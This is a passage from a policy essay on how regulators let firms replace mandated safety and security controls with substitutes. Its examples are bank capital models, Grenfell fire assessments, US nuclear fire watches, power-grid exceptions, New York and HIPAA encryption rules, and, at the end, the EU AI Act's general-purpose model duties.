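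A lower estimate saves the bank money. Suppose the capital requirement is 8 percent of risk-weighted lending and a bank has lent €100 million. At a standard weight of 100 percent, it needs €8 million of capital. If its own model produces a weight of 60 percent, it needs €4.8 million and can use the other €3.2 million to support more loans.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual loans to study what happened when Germany introduced the model-based method. Because banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, the paper could compare loans under the two methods during the same period. It could also check the banks' estimates against the defaults that followed.

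In the working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 1 percent chance of default, 15 to 20 of them would default instead of 10. Loans made under the model-based method had higher default rates and higher losses than loans under the standard method, yet they carried significantly lower risk weights. The regulator had meant the models to match capital more closely to risk, but on these loans they matched it less closely.

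A low estimate can be an honest mistake. Germany adopted the method in 2007, just before the financial crisis, and any model built on data from good years would have predicted too few defaults. But honest error does not fully explain the low estimates. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates underreported risk by more. An earlier draft of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based method, which suggests that their prices accounted for risk that was missing from the figures they gave the regulator.

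A bank had years of records on defaults, and a supervisor had to approve its model before the bank could use it. A security chief in New York judging a substitute for MFA has almost no such data and needs nobody else's approval. If the banks' estimates were biased in their own favour even under those conditions, security chiefs' approvals probably are too. But the size of the banks' error doesn't show how large the security chiefs' error is, because a bank can gain a little from each slightly low estimate across thousands of loans, whereas a security chief makes a few yes-or-no decisions and may suffer personally if one of them goes wrong.

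The option also helped large banks at the expense of small ones, according to Behn and colleagues. Something similar could happen in New York, where a company without a security chief has to install MFA, while a larger competitor can have its security chief approve a substitute in writing.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the research, note that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant from them. They favour simpler rules that do not depend on a bank's own estimates, and international rules now cap how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement. Simple rules also have a drawback. If a bank must hold the same capital against safe and risky loans, it has a reason to make the risky ones. But the German results suggest that the models lacked the accuracy that was supposed to justify their complexity.

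### Fire assessments in place of tests

Even an outside expert who judges a substitute may not be very independent of the firm that wants it. In England, builders could show that a tall building's outer wall would resist the spread of fire by having a laboratory test it. The laboratory built a section of the wall several metres high, with its panels, insulation and fire barriers, and lit a fire at the bottom. These tests were expensive, and each covered only the combination of materials tested. The industry came to accept a cheaper alternative called a desktop assessment, in which a fire specialist looked at tests on other walls and gave an opinion on whether the untested wall would have passed. The specialist's client was usually a firm that wanted to build or sell the wall.

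In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The chairman of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the main reason the flames spread so quickly was the cladding panels, whose polyethylene cores fed the fire. The inquiry's later *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, therefore examines the law and official guidance on external walls in detail. The inquiry considers it essential that materials and products undergo appropriate tests, and that manufacturers back their claims with reliable information about the results.

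Those findings concern the panels and the need for reliable tests, and do not establish that a desktop assessment caused the fire. The case against desktop assessments is inferred from how they work. A specialist who reasons from one wall to another has to predict how the new combination of parts will burn. A panel and an insulation board may each have performed acceptably in a different wall and still make a fire worse together, for much the same reason that the lender's two controls fail together. The specialist also depends on other people's test reports, so one misleading report can affect every assessment that uses it. A client who dislikes one specialist's opinion can also pay for another, and the building inspector may then see only the favourable one.

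## When temporary substitutes last and accumulate

A substitute can be sound when it is approved and still weaken the mandate later. It may stay in place for years after the firm could have made a proper repair. A site may also collect dozens of substitutes without anyone adding up their small risks. Both happened in fire protection at US nuclear plants.

### Fire barriers after Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including over 600 important to safety. It also impaired the reactor's cooling systems and prevented operators from monitoring the reactor normally, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

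A reactor gives off heat even after it shuts down, so some of its pumps have to keep working. Plants have a second set of the necessary cables and equipment in case the first fails, but this is little help if one fire can destroy both. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore ordered plants to protect one set from fire. Where both sets ran through the same area, a plant could choose among three methods:

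- a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and an automatic system such as sprinklers;
- a barrier able to withstand a three-hour fire in a laboratory test;
- a barrier able to withstand a one-hour fire, plus detectors and sprinklers.

The barrier could be a wall or a "fire wrap", a protective material around the cables. The rule applied directly to reactors running before 1979, and the NRC put similar conditions in the licences of newer ones.

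Some older plants could not comply, because their builders had laid the cables before the rule existed. The NRC granted an exemption if a plant could show that it was equally safe in some other way, and by 2001 it had granted about 900. Many exemptions let employees do by hand what equipment with protected cables would have done automatically, such as opening a valve or stopping a faulty pump. GAO visited one site that relied on 584 of these manual actions, which the NRC had approved through 15 exemptions. At another, employees would have to complete more than 20 actions within 25 minutes of a fire to shut the plant down safely. It is much harder to be sure that a crew can do all of this during a fire than to check that one person can reach one valve in time.

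Some plants also used manual actions that the NRC had never formally approved. Plant staff told the auditors that NRC officials had sometimes agreed to them orally, or had approved the same action in a similar situation elsewhere.

### Fire watches that lasted for years

Exemptions were for plants that could not meet the rule. When a barrier was defective, a plant could use an "interim compensatory measure" until the barrier was repaired. This was usually a fire watch, in which employees stand in one place or patrol the plant looking for signs of fire. The plant did not have to ask the NRC first, as with a failed alarm under the nuclear security rules.

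A fire watch is a sensible way to cover a two-week repair, but one plant that GAO visited had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals around openings in its fire barriers. GAO chose its 10 sites, out of 65 nationwide, for variety and not at random, so the example does not show how common such long watches were.

Many watches began because a popular fire wrap, Thermo-Lag, failed new tests in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The NRC's inspector general found in 1992 that the agency and the plants had relied on false test results. Small tests in 1993 then raised doubts about Hemyc, another common wrap. The NRC took more than ten years to complete large-scale tests, which Hemyc failed, and to tell plants how to respond. Some of the delay was therefore the regulator's fault, since a plant had little reason to replace one doubtful wrap with another.

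The NRC's guidance was that plants should make repairs promptly, and from 1997 the agency said it would consider enforcement if a plant missed the first available opportunity without a good reason, but it never set a maximum period. It also had no central list of fire watches, manual actions or exemptions, and had stopped tracking exemptions in 2001 because plants were requesting fewer of them. The NRC inspectors stationed at each plant knew which watches were running there, but headquarters rarely reviewed this information. Nobody could easily find out how many watches had lasted more than a year, or which plants combined long watches with many exemptions. GAO recommended a central database, a limit on how long a plant could use an interim measure, and deadlines for ending measures that had exceeded the limit.

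Klein (2008), then the NRC's chairman, wrote in December that staff were acting on GAO's recommendations. But in April 2009 the NRC told Senator Tom Carper that adequate compensatory measures gave comparable protection "regardless of how long those compensatory measures are employed". It argued that plants have several layers of fire protection, so a defect in one does not defeat the others, and that inspectors regularly check a sample of the measures. It also had a plan to address the causes of long-term use. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a follow-up from October 2012, found that the NRC had taken some other steps but had not implemented the recommendation on long-term use.

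The NRC's argument is valid if a fire watch is as good as the barrier, because a plant could then keep the watch forever without losing any protection. If the watch is even slightly worse, its duration matters, because a five-year watch exposes the plant to the extra risk for 130 times as long as a two-week watch. NRC officials had told GAO that they preferred barriers because barriers were more reliable than human action. An employee who patrols once an hour can miss a fire that starts just after the last visit, and employees on a patrol that has found nothing for four years are probably less alert than those on a new one.

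The fire record is only somewhat reassuring. Plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and NRC officials said that none had threatened a safe shutdown. But if each fire had a 2.4 percent chance of doing so, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 125 would. At roughly ten fires a year, that rate would mean a dangerous fire about every four years. Most of the 125 also happened away from the shutdown equipment or while the reactor was already off for refuelling, so they hardly tested the fire watches.

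### The industry's objections and the risk-informed standard

The industry thought full compliance would cost a lot and add little safety. In 2005 the NRC proposed to allow manual actions without individual exemptions if the plant had automatic detection and sprinklers in the area. Staff at one reactor estimated that this and related proposals could cost up to $12 million there, and the industry predicted that many plants would ask for exemptions from the new rule. The NRC withdrew the proposal in 2006 and gave plants until March 2009 to get exemptions for their unapproved manual actions or change their designs.

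The two sides also disagreed about short circuits, which can make pumps and valves start or stop by themselves when a fire damages cables. Plant operators had planned for these malfunctions one at a time, with the NRC's approval, but in 2001 the industry's own tests showed that several could happen together. Industry officials replied that the tests represented a worst case, that multiple malfunctions were highly improbable in a real plant, and that the NRC's requirements were impossible to meet.

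Since 2004 the NRC has let plants adopt a risk-informed standard from the National Fire Protection Association instead of following the old rule. Under the standard, a plant estimates where fires are likely to start, what they would damage and how that damage would affect a shutdown. It can then concentrate on the most dangerous areas. By May 2008 the operators of 46 of the country's 104 reactors had said they would switch. Officials at a site with two reactors expected to eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions.

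Under the old rule, a plant that lacked a required barrier was in violation unless it had an exemption, but under the new standard it might not need the barrier if analysis showed little risk in that area. NRC officials told GAO that some interim measures would stay in place until plants had switched to the new standard, and that many could then end because they concerned minor risks. A plant could therefore end a five-year fire watch without repairing anything. That is reasonable if the analysis is right, since the old rule treated all plants alike and some of the barriers it required probably protected against very little. An analysis could also show that a plant needed expensive new protection.

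The new standard deals with accumulated exemptions better because one model of the whole plant can add up risks that the NRC had considered in hundreds of separate decisions. But the model needs good data, and few serious fires had occurred since Browns Ferry to provide it. Experts also told the auditors that a model does not account for any type of fire its developers leave out, that human error is difficult to model, and that an inspector can enforce a specific requirement more easily than a risk estimate. The two pilot sites each expected to spend $5 million to $10 million on the change. In 2012, 57 reactors were still operating under the old rules.

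### Exceptions for old equipment on the power grid

Regulators of the North American power grid kept much better records. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. When FERC approved the first set in 2008, power companies had a lot of equipment that was built to last decades but could not do everything the standards required. FERC (2026) explains that it created "technical feasibility exceptions" so companies would not have to retire this equipment early or replace it at great cost.

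The company had to apply to a regional body, describe its compensating measures and get a senior manager's approval. It also needed a plan and a timetable for ending the exception, unless it could justify not having one. Companies used the option heavily, and NERC had processed 3,800 requests by 2013, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Revisions to CIP Standards Exemption Process* (2013). In 2015, more than 4,300 exceptions were active. The regional bodies approved 342 new requests and refused two in the year to June 2015, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Submits Wide Area Analysis on Use of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2015).

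By June 2024 only 329 exceptions were left. Most of the reduction came from a rewrite of the standards. Over 82 percent of the exceptions active in 2015 were due to end on 1 April 2016 because the new version had no comparable requirement that allowed for them. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much old equipment companies had replaced, although replacement did account for most of the 44 exceptions that ended in the year to June 2024.

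The remaining exceptions are temporary mainly because equipment eventually wears out. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) attributes 294 of the 329 to measures that were "not technically possible", and at most four had a scheduled end date. The largest group, 140, concerned a requirement that devices lock an account or raise an alert after repeated wrong passwords.

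The number of exceptions is also a poor measure of how much equipment they cover. There were as many exceptions in 2024 as in 2023, but the number of devices and systems covered rose by about 5 percent, to 11,051. In Texas, five exceptions accounted for 84 percent of the covered equipment. With the regional body's approval, a company can add devices to an existing exception without increasing the number of exceptions.

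NERC concludes that the exceptions have not harmed reliability and that the resulting security is comparable to strict compliance. This conclusion comes from a task force of specialists from NERC and the regional bodies, which approve the exceptions. NERC does not compare security incidents at companies with and without them. The refusals do not suggest strict scrutiny of the substitutes. The regional bodies refused seven requests in the year to June 2024, none because of the proposed substitute. The reasons included miscounted equipment, an exception the company did not need and, in one case, a mistake by the regional body. However, reviewers may have persuaded companies to improve weak proposals before deciding on them. NERC also reports that most of the compensating measures consist of complying with related security standards. The payment card standard's "above and beyond" criterion limits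 this kind of double counting.

In March 2026 FERC approved new standards that replace the wording for these exceptions with the phrase "per system capability" in nine requirements and use it to add an exception to six others. A company will decide for itself whether its equipment can meet a requirement and, if not, choose an equally effective alternative. Power companies had complained that the old process delayed security improvements because they had to seek approval again whenever they added a device to an exception, even if the safeguards for that exception had not changed. NERC expects no large increase in exceptions, but the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, told FERC that companies will increasingly need them as the standards demand more advanced features.

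FERC agreed to drop advance approval but was unwilling to rely on occasional audits. It ordered NERC to set criteria for using the exception, to require companies to report each use and the alternative measures taken, and to publish yearly totals. The first yearly report is due 12 months after the standards become mandatory, which would be mid-2029. Without these reports, the official number of technical feasibility exceptions would fall to zero while the old devices stayed in use.

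### How small allowances add up

Suppose a company has ten systems, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of a break-in every year with the mandated control in place. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 percent. If the company gets an exception for each system, and the substitute controls leave each with a 2 percent chance, the overall chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 percent.

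| Systems with a substitute | At least one break-in within a year | At least one within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 63.6% |

The first exception adds only 1.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a break-in, and a reviewer might well accept that to keep a useful machine running. The other nine requests look much the same. With the substitutes in place, the chance of a break-in is less than one in five over one year, but a break-in is more likely than not over five years.

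These figures assume that break-ins are independent, both between systems and from one year to the next. Real systems often share weaknesses, as the lender's two laptop checks did. Power companies use similar compensating measures, such as stricter firewall rules, for most of their exceptions, and a single flaw in a firewall could expose every device behind it. In the extreme case, where all ten systems are compromised together or not at all, the yearly chance of a break-in is only 2 percent, but the intruder gets into all ten. The expected number of compromised systems rises from 0.05 to 0.2 a year whether or not break-ins are independent.

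### The cost of refusing exceptions

The nuclear and electricity cases lack a comparison group of similar sites without exceptions, so they cannot show how much harm the exceptions caused or whether refusing them would have been safer. If the NRC had refused every exemption and fire watch, some plants might have had to close or shut down for long periods while they rerouted cables. A plant that rushed to replace its Thermo-Lag in the early 1990s might have chosen Hemyc, which also failed. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, warned FERC that replacing old equipment immediately could leave equipment incompatible with other systems on the grid. FERC accepted that this could threaten reliability.

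Congress faced a similar choice over the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, it passed a law in December 2020 that gave manufacturers two years to finish certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Such a system ranks warnings by urgency, so that pilots facing several at once know which to deal with first. As the deadline approached, two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still uncertified. Boeing argued that pilots who move between versions would be safer if the cockpits stayed alike.

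In December 2022 Congress exempted the two versions permanently and in return required safety changes across the MAX family. The aircraft must have an additional check on the angle at which the wing meets the air, because false readings of this angle contributed to both crashes. Pilots must also have a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Within three years of the MAX 10's certification, airlines must make the same changes to the MAX 8s and 9s they already fly, so the substitute will improve hundreds of older aircraft that the original mandate did not cover.

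## Limits that keep substitution from emptying the mandate

Congress could bargain with Boeing because the exception concerned one manufacturer and two aircraft. A regulator that oversees thousands of firms cannot negotiate each substitute, so it has to write limits into the rule. The strictest limit is to allow no substitute for certain measures.

### Encryption that New York companies cannot replace

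New York's financial regulation requires companies to encrypt stored data and data sent over external networks. Companies could once use another control for either if they found encryption infeasible and their security chief approved the substitute. In 2023, the New York State Department of Financial Services amended the regulation to remove this option for data sent over external networks, but kept it for stored data. The change took effect in November 2024.

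Treating stored data and data sent over the internet differently makes technical sense. A company controls the machines that store its data, so it can protect them with a locked room or a firewall. Data on the internet passes through other people's equipment, where the company can do little to protect it except encrypt it. The limit also makes inspection simple again, because an inspector can check whether a connection is encrypted without judging a memo about alternatives.

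A measure that firms cannot replace may become outdated, but the wording of New York's rule reduces this risk. NYDFS's *Encryption of Nonpublic Information* requires encryption "that meets industry standards" and names no particular method. If researchers break one method, companies must switch to a better one without waiting for the rule to change. In its reply to comments on the amendment, quoted in Levine's *Reading the Fine Print*, the department called its standards minimum practices for all companies "regardless of their risk assessment" and added that it generally tries to avoid mandating specific technologies.

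The burden falls on companies whose partners cannot support the required control. Suppose a lender must send loan files to a county office whose old system cannot receive encrypted transfers. The lender may not send the files unencrypted and make up for it with extra monitoring. It has to deliver them on an encrypted drive, wait for the county to upgrade, or break the rule and risk a penalty.

New York can be strict partly because it exempts small companies from the encryption section. The exemption covers any company with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in yearly revenue, or less than $15 million in assets. These companies must still run a programme that protects their data.

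The department is also less strict about other measures. The largest companies must block commonly used passwords, and may use a substitute only where blocking is infeasible. They must also install software that monitors their machines, but the security chief may approve a substitute even where the software would work. A list of measures that allow no substitutes has to stay short, because each measure must suit nearly every firm it covers.

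### HIPAA's "addressable" measures

The American rules on health data give firms much more freedom. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It sets broad standards, such as controlling who can see records, and lists detailed measures under many of these standards. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the rule in 2003, it labelled each measure "required" or "addressable". Firms must take the 13 measures that were required from the start, because HHS considered them so basic that nobody could protect patient data without them.

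For an addressable measure, such as encryption, eCFR's *Security standards* sets out a procedure:

1. The firm assesses whether the measure is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its circumstances. It must consider its size, its equipment, the cost, and how likely and serious the risks are.
2. If the measure is reasonable and appropriate, the firm must take it.
3. If not, the firm must document why and take an equivalent alternative, provided that the alternative is reasonable and appropriate.

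The proviso in the last step means that a firm may sometimes adopt neither the specified measure nor an alternative. HHS lists this option in its guidance. Suppose a rural clinic has an old X-ray machine that cannot encrypt its images, and a new one costs $200,000. The clinic could reasonably decide not to replace the machine yet. But it could keep the old one in a locked room for very little money, so it would have to do that or something equivalent. It could do nothing only if every alternative were also unreasonable.

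"Addressable" therefore never meant optional, but some firms apparently treated it that way. In January 2025, HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed to end the distinction. HHS investigators had found firms omitting addressable measures that would have been reasonable for them, and the department was also concerned that firms were thinking mainly about cost and too little about risk.

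One of the department's own examples shows that the label was not the only problem. After a thief stole a laptop from a Rhode Island health system, investigators found signs that the organisation had failed to encrypt patient data despite deciding to. Its duty to encrypt was already clear, so a stricter label would not have changed that duty.

HHS's better argument is that encryption has become cheaper. In 2003 the tools were expensive and hard to use, so it made sense for each firm to assess whether it needed them. Most software now has encryption built in, and the assessment nearly always comes out the same way. In Kaplow's terms, the question is now common and uniform enough for the regulator to settle it once for everyone.

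The department's advisory committee had recommended a milder change in 2022. Firms would still have been able to choose a documented, reasonable alternative, but could no longer have done neither. The committee also wanted HHS to define compensating controls more specifically and give more examples. HHS went further and proposed to make every measure compulsory, with "specific, limited exceptions". A firm could leave patient data unencrypted only if:

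- its current equipment does not support up-to-date encryption, and it is carrying out a written plan to move the data to equipment that does;
- a patient has asked to receive their own records unencrypted, and the firm has explained the risks;
- an emergency has made encryption infeasible;
- the data is on an authorised medical device, under conditions that depend on when the manufacturer sought authorisation and whether it still supports the device.

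A firm using an exception would have to document it at the time and adopt compensating controls approved by its own security official. The official would have to review those controls in writing at least once a year. For newer medical devices that the manufacturer still supports, HHS would presume that the controls were adequate if the firm followed the security instructions on the device's label.

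HHS would still allow substitutes for encryption, but in fewer cases. An inspector can more easily check whether a machine supports encryption than whether encryption would have been "reasonable". But the person approving the substitute would still work for the firm. The firm would also set its own deadline for replacing old equipment, though HHS would require that deadline to be reasonable. For example, a firm that planned to move data off a single flash drive within 30 days could not take a year.

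None of this is in force. HHS was due to take final action in May 2026, but *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the federal regulatory agenda now lists the proposal as a long-term action. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that July 2027 is only an estimate and that HHS has not explained the delay. Until a final rule takes effect, firms can still use the procedure for addressable measures.

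### What hospitals and small providers object to

Hospitals object mainly to the cost. HHS estimated that firms would spend $9 billion on compliance in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four. CHIME (2025), an association of hospital technology executives, calls these figures far too low. HHS assumed that a firm would need an average of 1.5 hours to introduce multi-factor authentication, including half an hour to choose a product, and 4.5 hours to divide its network into separate sections. The averages include small practices, but they are hard to believe for a hospital with hundreds of connected systems. However, the $9 billion covers the whole proposal, including audits and yearly penetration tests, so it does not measure the cost of ending the addressable category alone.

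CHIME also expects small and rural providers to close if HHS adopts the rule. HHS replies that weak security can close a hospital too, and cites one in rural Illinois that shut in 2023, partly because a cyberattack had kept it from billing insurers for months. Small providers could meet the requirements by renting a secure records system instead of running their own. Neither side estimates how many providers would close with or without the rule. 24x7 reports that HIMSS, a health-technology society, took a more moderate position and asked HHS to consider requirements that small practices could scale to their needs.

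The deadline is another problem. CHIME criticises a "60-day window", but Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) puts the total at 240 days, because firms would have another 180 days to comply after the rule took effect. That is still short for a hospital that must buy equipment and renegotiate contracts. The original HIPAA rules allowed two years.

CHIME's own evidence weakens its case against an encryption mandate. In its 2024 survey, which covered nearly 48,000 facilities, 99 percent of respondents said they already encrypted stored data on their devices. If so, a mandate would add little expense or security for most of them. CHIME answers that encrypting data again on servers would add complexity and more keys to manage. Also, providers that answer a survey about digital technology are probably better equipped than those that do not.

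### A limit on the total

A regulator can let firms judge their own risks but limit how much they gain from doing so. Bank regulators do this with an *output floor*, agreed in December 2017 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international standard-setter. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its total risk-weighted assets by the standard method. If the models produce a total below 72.5 percent of the standard one, the bank must use the 72.5 percent figure.

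The bank in the earlier example had lent €100 million, and its model cut its capital requirement from €8 million to €4.8 million. With the floor, it would need 0.725 × €8 million, or €5.8 million. The floor applies even if nobody proves the model wrong, which is useful because the German evidence suggests that supervisors can approve models that turn out to be biased.

Because the floor applies to the total, it does not rule out every low estimate. Suppose a bank has two groups of loans, each worth €100 million and each with a standard risk weight of 100 percent. Its models give weights of 50 percent for one group and 95 percent for the other. The risk-weighted total is €145 million, exactly 72.5 percent of the €200 million under the standard weights, so the bank can use both estimates even if the first is much too low.

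The floor also penalises banks with accurate models, because a bank whose loans really are very safe must hold extra capital against them. Once the floor determines a bank's capital requirement, choosing safer borrowers within the same standard category does not lower it, so the bank may prefer riskier borrowers who pay more interest.

Countries have adopted the floor slowly. The European Union introduced it in January 2025 at 50 percent, to rise to 72.5 percent by 2030, and Britain scheduled its version to start in January 2027. Canada had begun earlier but in February 2025 postponed increases beyond 67.5 percent because it was unclear when other countries would follow. American law has been stricter since 2010 and does not let the largest banks use their models to go below the standard minimum requirement.

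Security regulators have no common unit for adding up the risk from different substitutes, but they could limit how many systems use them. In the earlier example of ten systems, using substitutes on all of them raised the yearly chance of a break-in from 4.9 to 18.3 percent. If the company could use substitutes on only two, the chance would be 7.7 percent (1 − 0.995⁸ × 0.98²). The regulator would have to count devices rather than approvals, because one approval can cover a great many devices, as in the Texas power grid.

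### Approval, expiry and a register

Outside approval keeps a firm from judging its own substitute, which it has an interest in approving. The payment card standard bars assessors from judging controls they helped design, and an employer seeking a permanent workplace variance must prove to the regulator that workers will be equally safe. But approval takes time and staff, and it can become routine. This may have happened on the power grid, where the regional bodies refused very few requests.

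A time limit keeps a temporary substitute from becoming permanent through neglect. The limit can be a fixed date or an event. Under the HIPAA proposal, the emergency exception would end as soon as encryption became feasible again, even if the emergency continued. The exception would then last only as long as the reason for it, but somebody has to notice that encryption has become feasible. A fixed date needs no such judgement, but it may arrive before the firm is ready, as it did for Boeing.

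New York already requires companies to keep information that could help set expiry dates. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules*, companies must now keep an inventory that shows, among other things, when the manufacturer's support for each system ends. After that date a system usually stops receiving security fixes, so a substitute that was once adequate may no longer be. The department could make approvals for old systems expire on that date, but the regulation does not link approvals to the end of support.

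A register would let the regulator see how many substitutes exist and how long each has been in place, which nobody could easily do for the nuclear fire watches. New York companies don't have to send the department a list of their substitutes. Intruders could use a central list to find weakly protected systems, so the regulator would have to guard it carefully or collect only totals by type of system and reason for the exception.

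### Mock attacks

A substitute can fail even if it has been independently approved, registered and given an expiry date. A mock attack tests more directly whether it works. Under a 2005 law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must hold such exercises at nuclear power plants at least once every three years. A trained team, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition, tries to reach and "destroy" a group of components whose loss could damage the reactor fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop them. If the exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant must promptly correct it or put a temporary measure in place.

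The exercise tests the whole defence, including any substitutes, so it will presumably matter more if the NRC drops its minimum number of armed responders.

Plants can prepare for an exercise in ways that make it unrealistic. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office found that plants had used more guards in exercises than they normally had on duty. The attackers had not trained in terrorist tactics, and some carried rubber guns. The following year, the industry hired attackers from a company that also supplied guards to many of the plants, so the company had a reason not to make its own guards look bad.

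Few exercises take place, so winning them is weak evidence. A plant that would lose to one attack in five has a 64 percent chance of winning two exercises in a row. Losing is more informative because it shows that at least one plausible attack works.

Mock attacks on computers are cheaper, and testers can repeat them more often. New York requires most companies to run one every year, but a qualified employee may carry it out, and the testers do not have to attack the substitutes specifically. A regulator could require testers to attack the substitutes and specify where each attack starts. The lender whose two login checks depended on the same laptop would have found the problem with one test that started from a captured laptop.

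### When no substitute is lawful

Firms that cannot lawfully use a substitute may break the rule without reporting it. CHIME warns that short deadlines will put hospitals in violation when they want to comply but cannot do so in time. This is plausible, but firms also break rules quietly when substitutes are available. National Securities never used the substitution clause, and some nuclear plants relied on manual actions without seeking formal exemptions. These cases do not show whether stricter limits would lead to more violations.

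New York's yearly filing is a partial remedy because it lets a company admit that it does not comply and commit to a timetable for complying. The department then knows about the gap, and the company does not have to pretend that a weak substitute is equivalent. But a company that expects a large fine for admitting a violation has a reason to stay silent, so the department would need to treat prompt admissions more leniently than concealment.

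Firms can also ask politicians for relief. In the joint letter *Request for Rescission of Biden Administration’s Proposed Regulation on HIPAA Security* (MGMA, 2025), CHIME and other health-care associations asked President Trump and the health secretary to withdraw the HIPAA proposal. In December, dozens of hospital systems and medical societies made the same request in a letter published by AAFP (2025), an association of family doctors. The American Hospital Association did not sign the first letter. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it preferred that the proposal be changed rather than withdrawn, and it asked HHS during the comment period to make the requirements voluntary.

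It is unclear whether this pressure caused the delay. Clark Hill suggests that HHS may be working through more than 4,000 comments, reviewing the policy under a new administration or preparing to narrow the proposal. Nearly two years after HHS proposed to stop them, firms can still decide that neither an addressable measure nor an alternative is reasonable. The advisory committee's milder change would have removed that option and might have met less resistance on its own, but this is hard to tell because many of the objections concerned the cost of the whole package.

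How strong the argument is that firms will be stuck with outdated measures depends on how the regulator words the mandate. The argument is weak against HHS's encryption proposal, which would require firms to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" as these change. It is much stronger against a rule that fixes one technique, such as the old decompression timetables that tunnel contractors could avoid only with a variance.

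### Matching the limit to the failure

The right limit depends on what has gone wrong. New York's MFA clause lets a firm approve its own substitute, so outside approval or a targeted test would help most. Banning substitutes would also exclude those that are better than a text-message code. In the case of the five-year fire watch, NRC inspectors at the plants knew which watches were running, so an expiry date and a register would have done more than another approval.

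| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute for core measures | Biased or mistaken approval | Measures that fit badly; quiet violations | In force in New York, but effect on break-ins unmeasured |
| Short list of permitted reasons | Substitution for convenience | Firm may still judge its own substitute | Only proposed for HIPAA |
| Limit on the total | Many small allowances; very low risk estimates | Errors that stay within the limit | Used for banks, untested for security |
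| Outside approval | Firm's interest in saying yes | Routine approvals and delay | Long use, but few refusals on the power grid |
| Expiry date | Temporary substitutes that last | Repeated extensions | Congress removed Boeing's deadline in return for other safety changes |
| Register | Substitutes that nobody counts | Quality of each substitute | First yearly report for the power grid due in 2029 |
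| Mock attack | Substitutes that work only on paper | Attacks that nobody tried | Finds weaknesses, but effect on real attacks unknown |

A register could also provide the evidence missing for the other limits. If a regulator knew which systems relied on substitutes, it could compare break-ins on those systems with those on systems that had the mandated measure. Firms tend to use substitutes on old equipment, which is probably easier to attack anyway, so the regulator would have to compare systems of similar age and type.

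## How current and proposed AI rules use the combination

The European Union's rules for advanced AI include a general duty, a list of security measures and a clause that lets developers replace items on the list. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them. Six companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Congress has several competing bills.

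### The EU's general duties

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55(1), the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
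- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duties to mitigate risks and to provide adequate security are general duties.

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following that standard will give a provider a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. This is in effect a compensating-control clause for the entire code. The provider must make its case to the regulator, as an employer does when applying for a workplace variance, but its methods only have to be adequate, which need not mean as good as the code's.

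Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), whose safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the EU AI Act, so a company that signs it gets less legal protection than it would from following a harmonised standard.

### Replacing a listed security measure

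Much of the Code's security section concerns theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Measure 6.1 requires a developer to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The glossary describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with good attack infrastructure but no access to the company. The developer must also include any other attackers it expects, such as foreign intelligence services, but it decides for itself which ones to expect.

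The Security Goal is much more precise than "reasonable security". A regulator could test compliance by hiring ten professionals to spend several months trying to break in. But the Code does not prescribe this test or set a pass mark, such as how many of these attacks the defences must stop.

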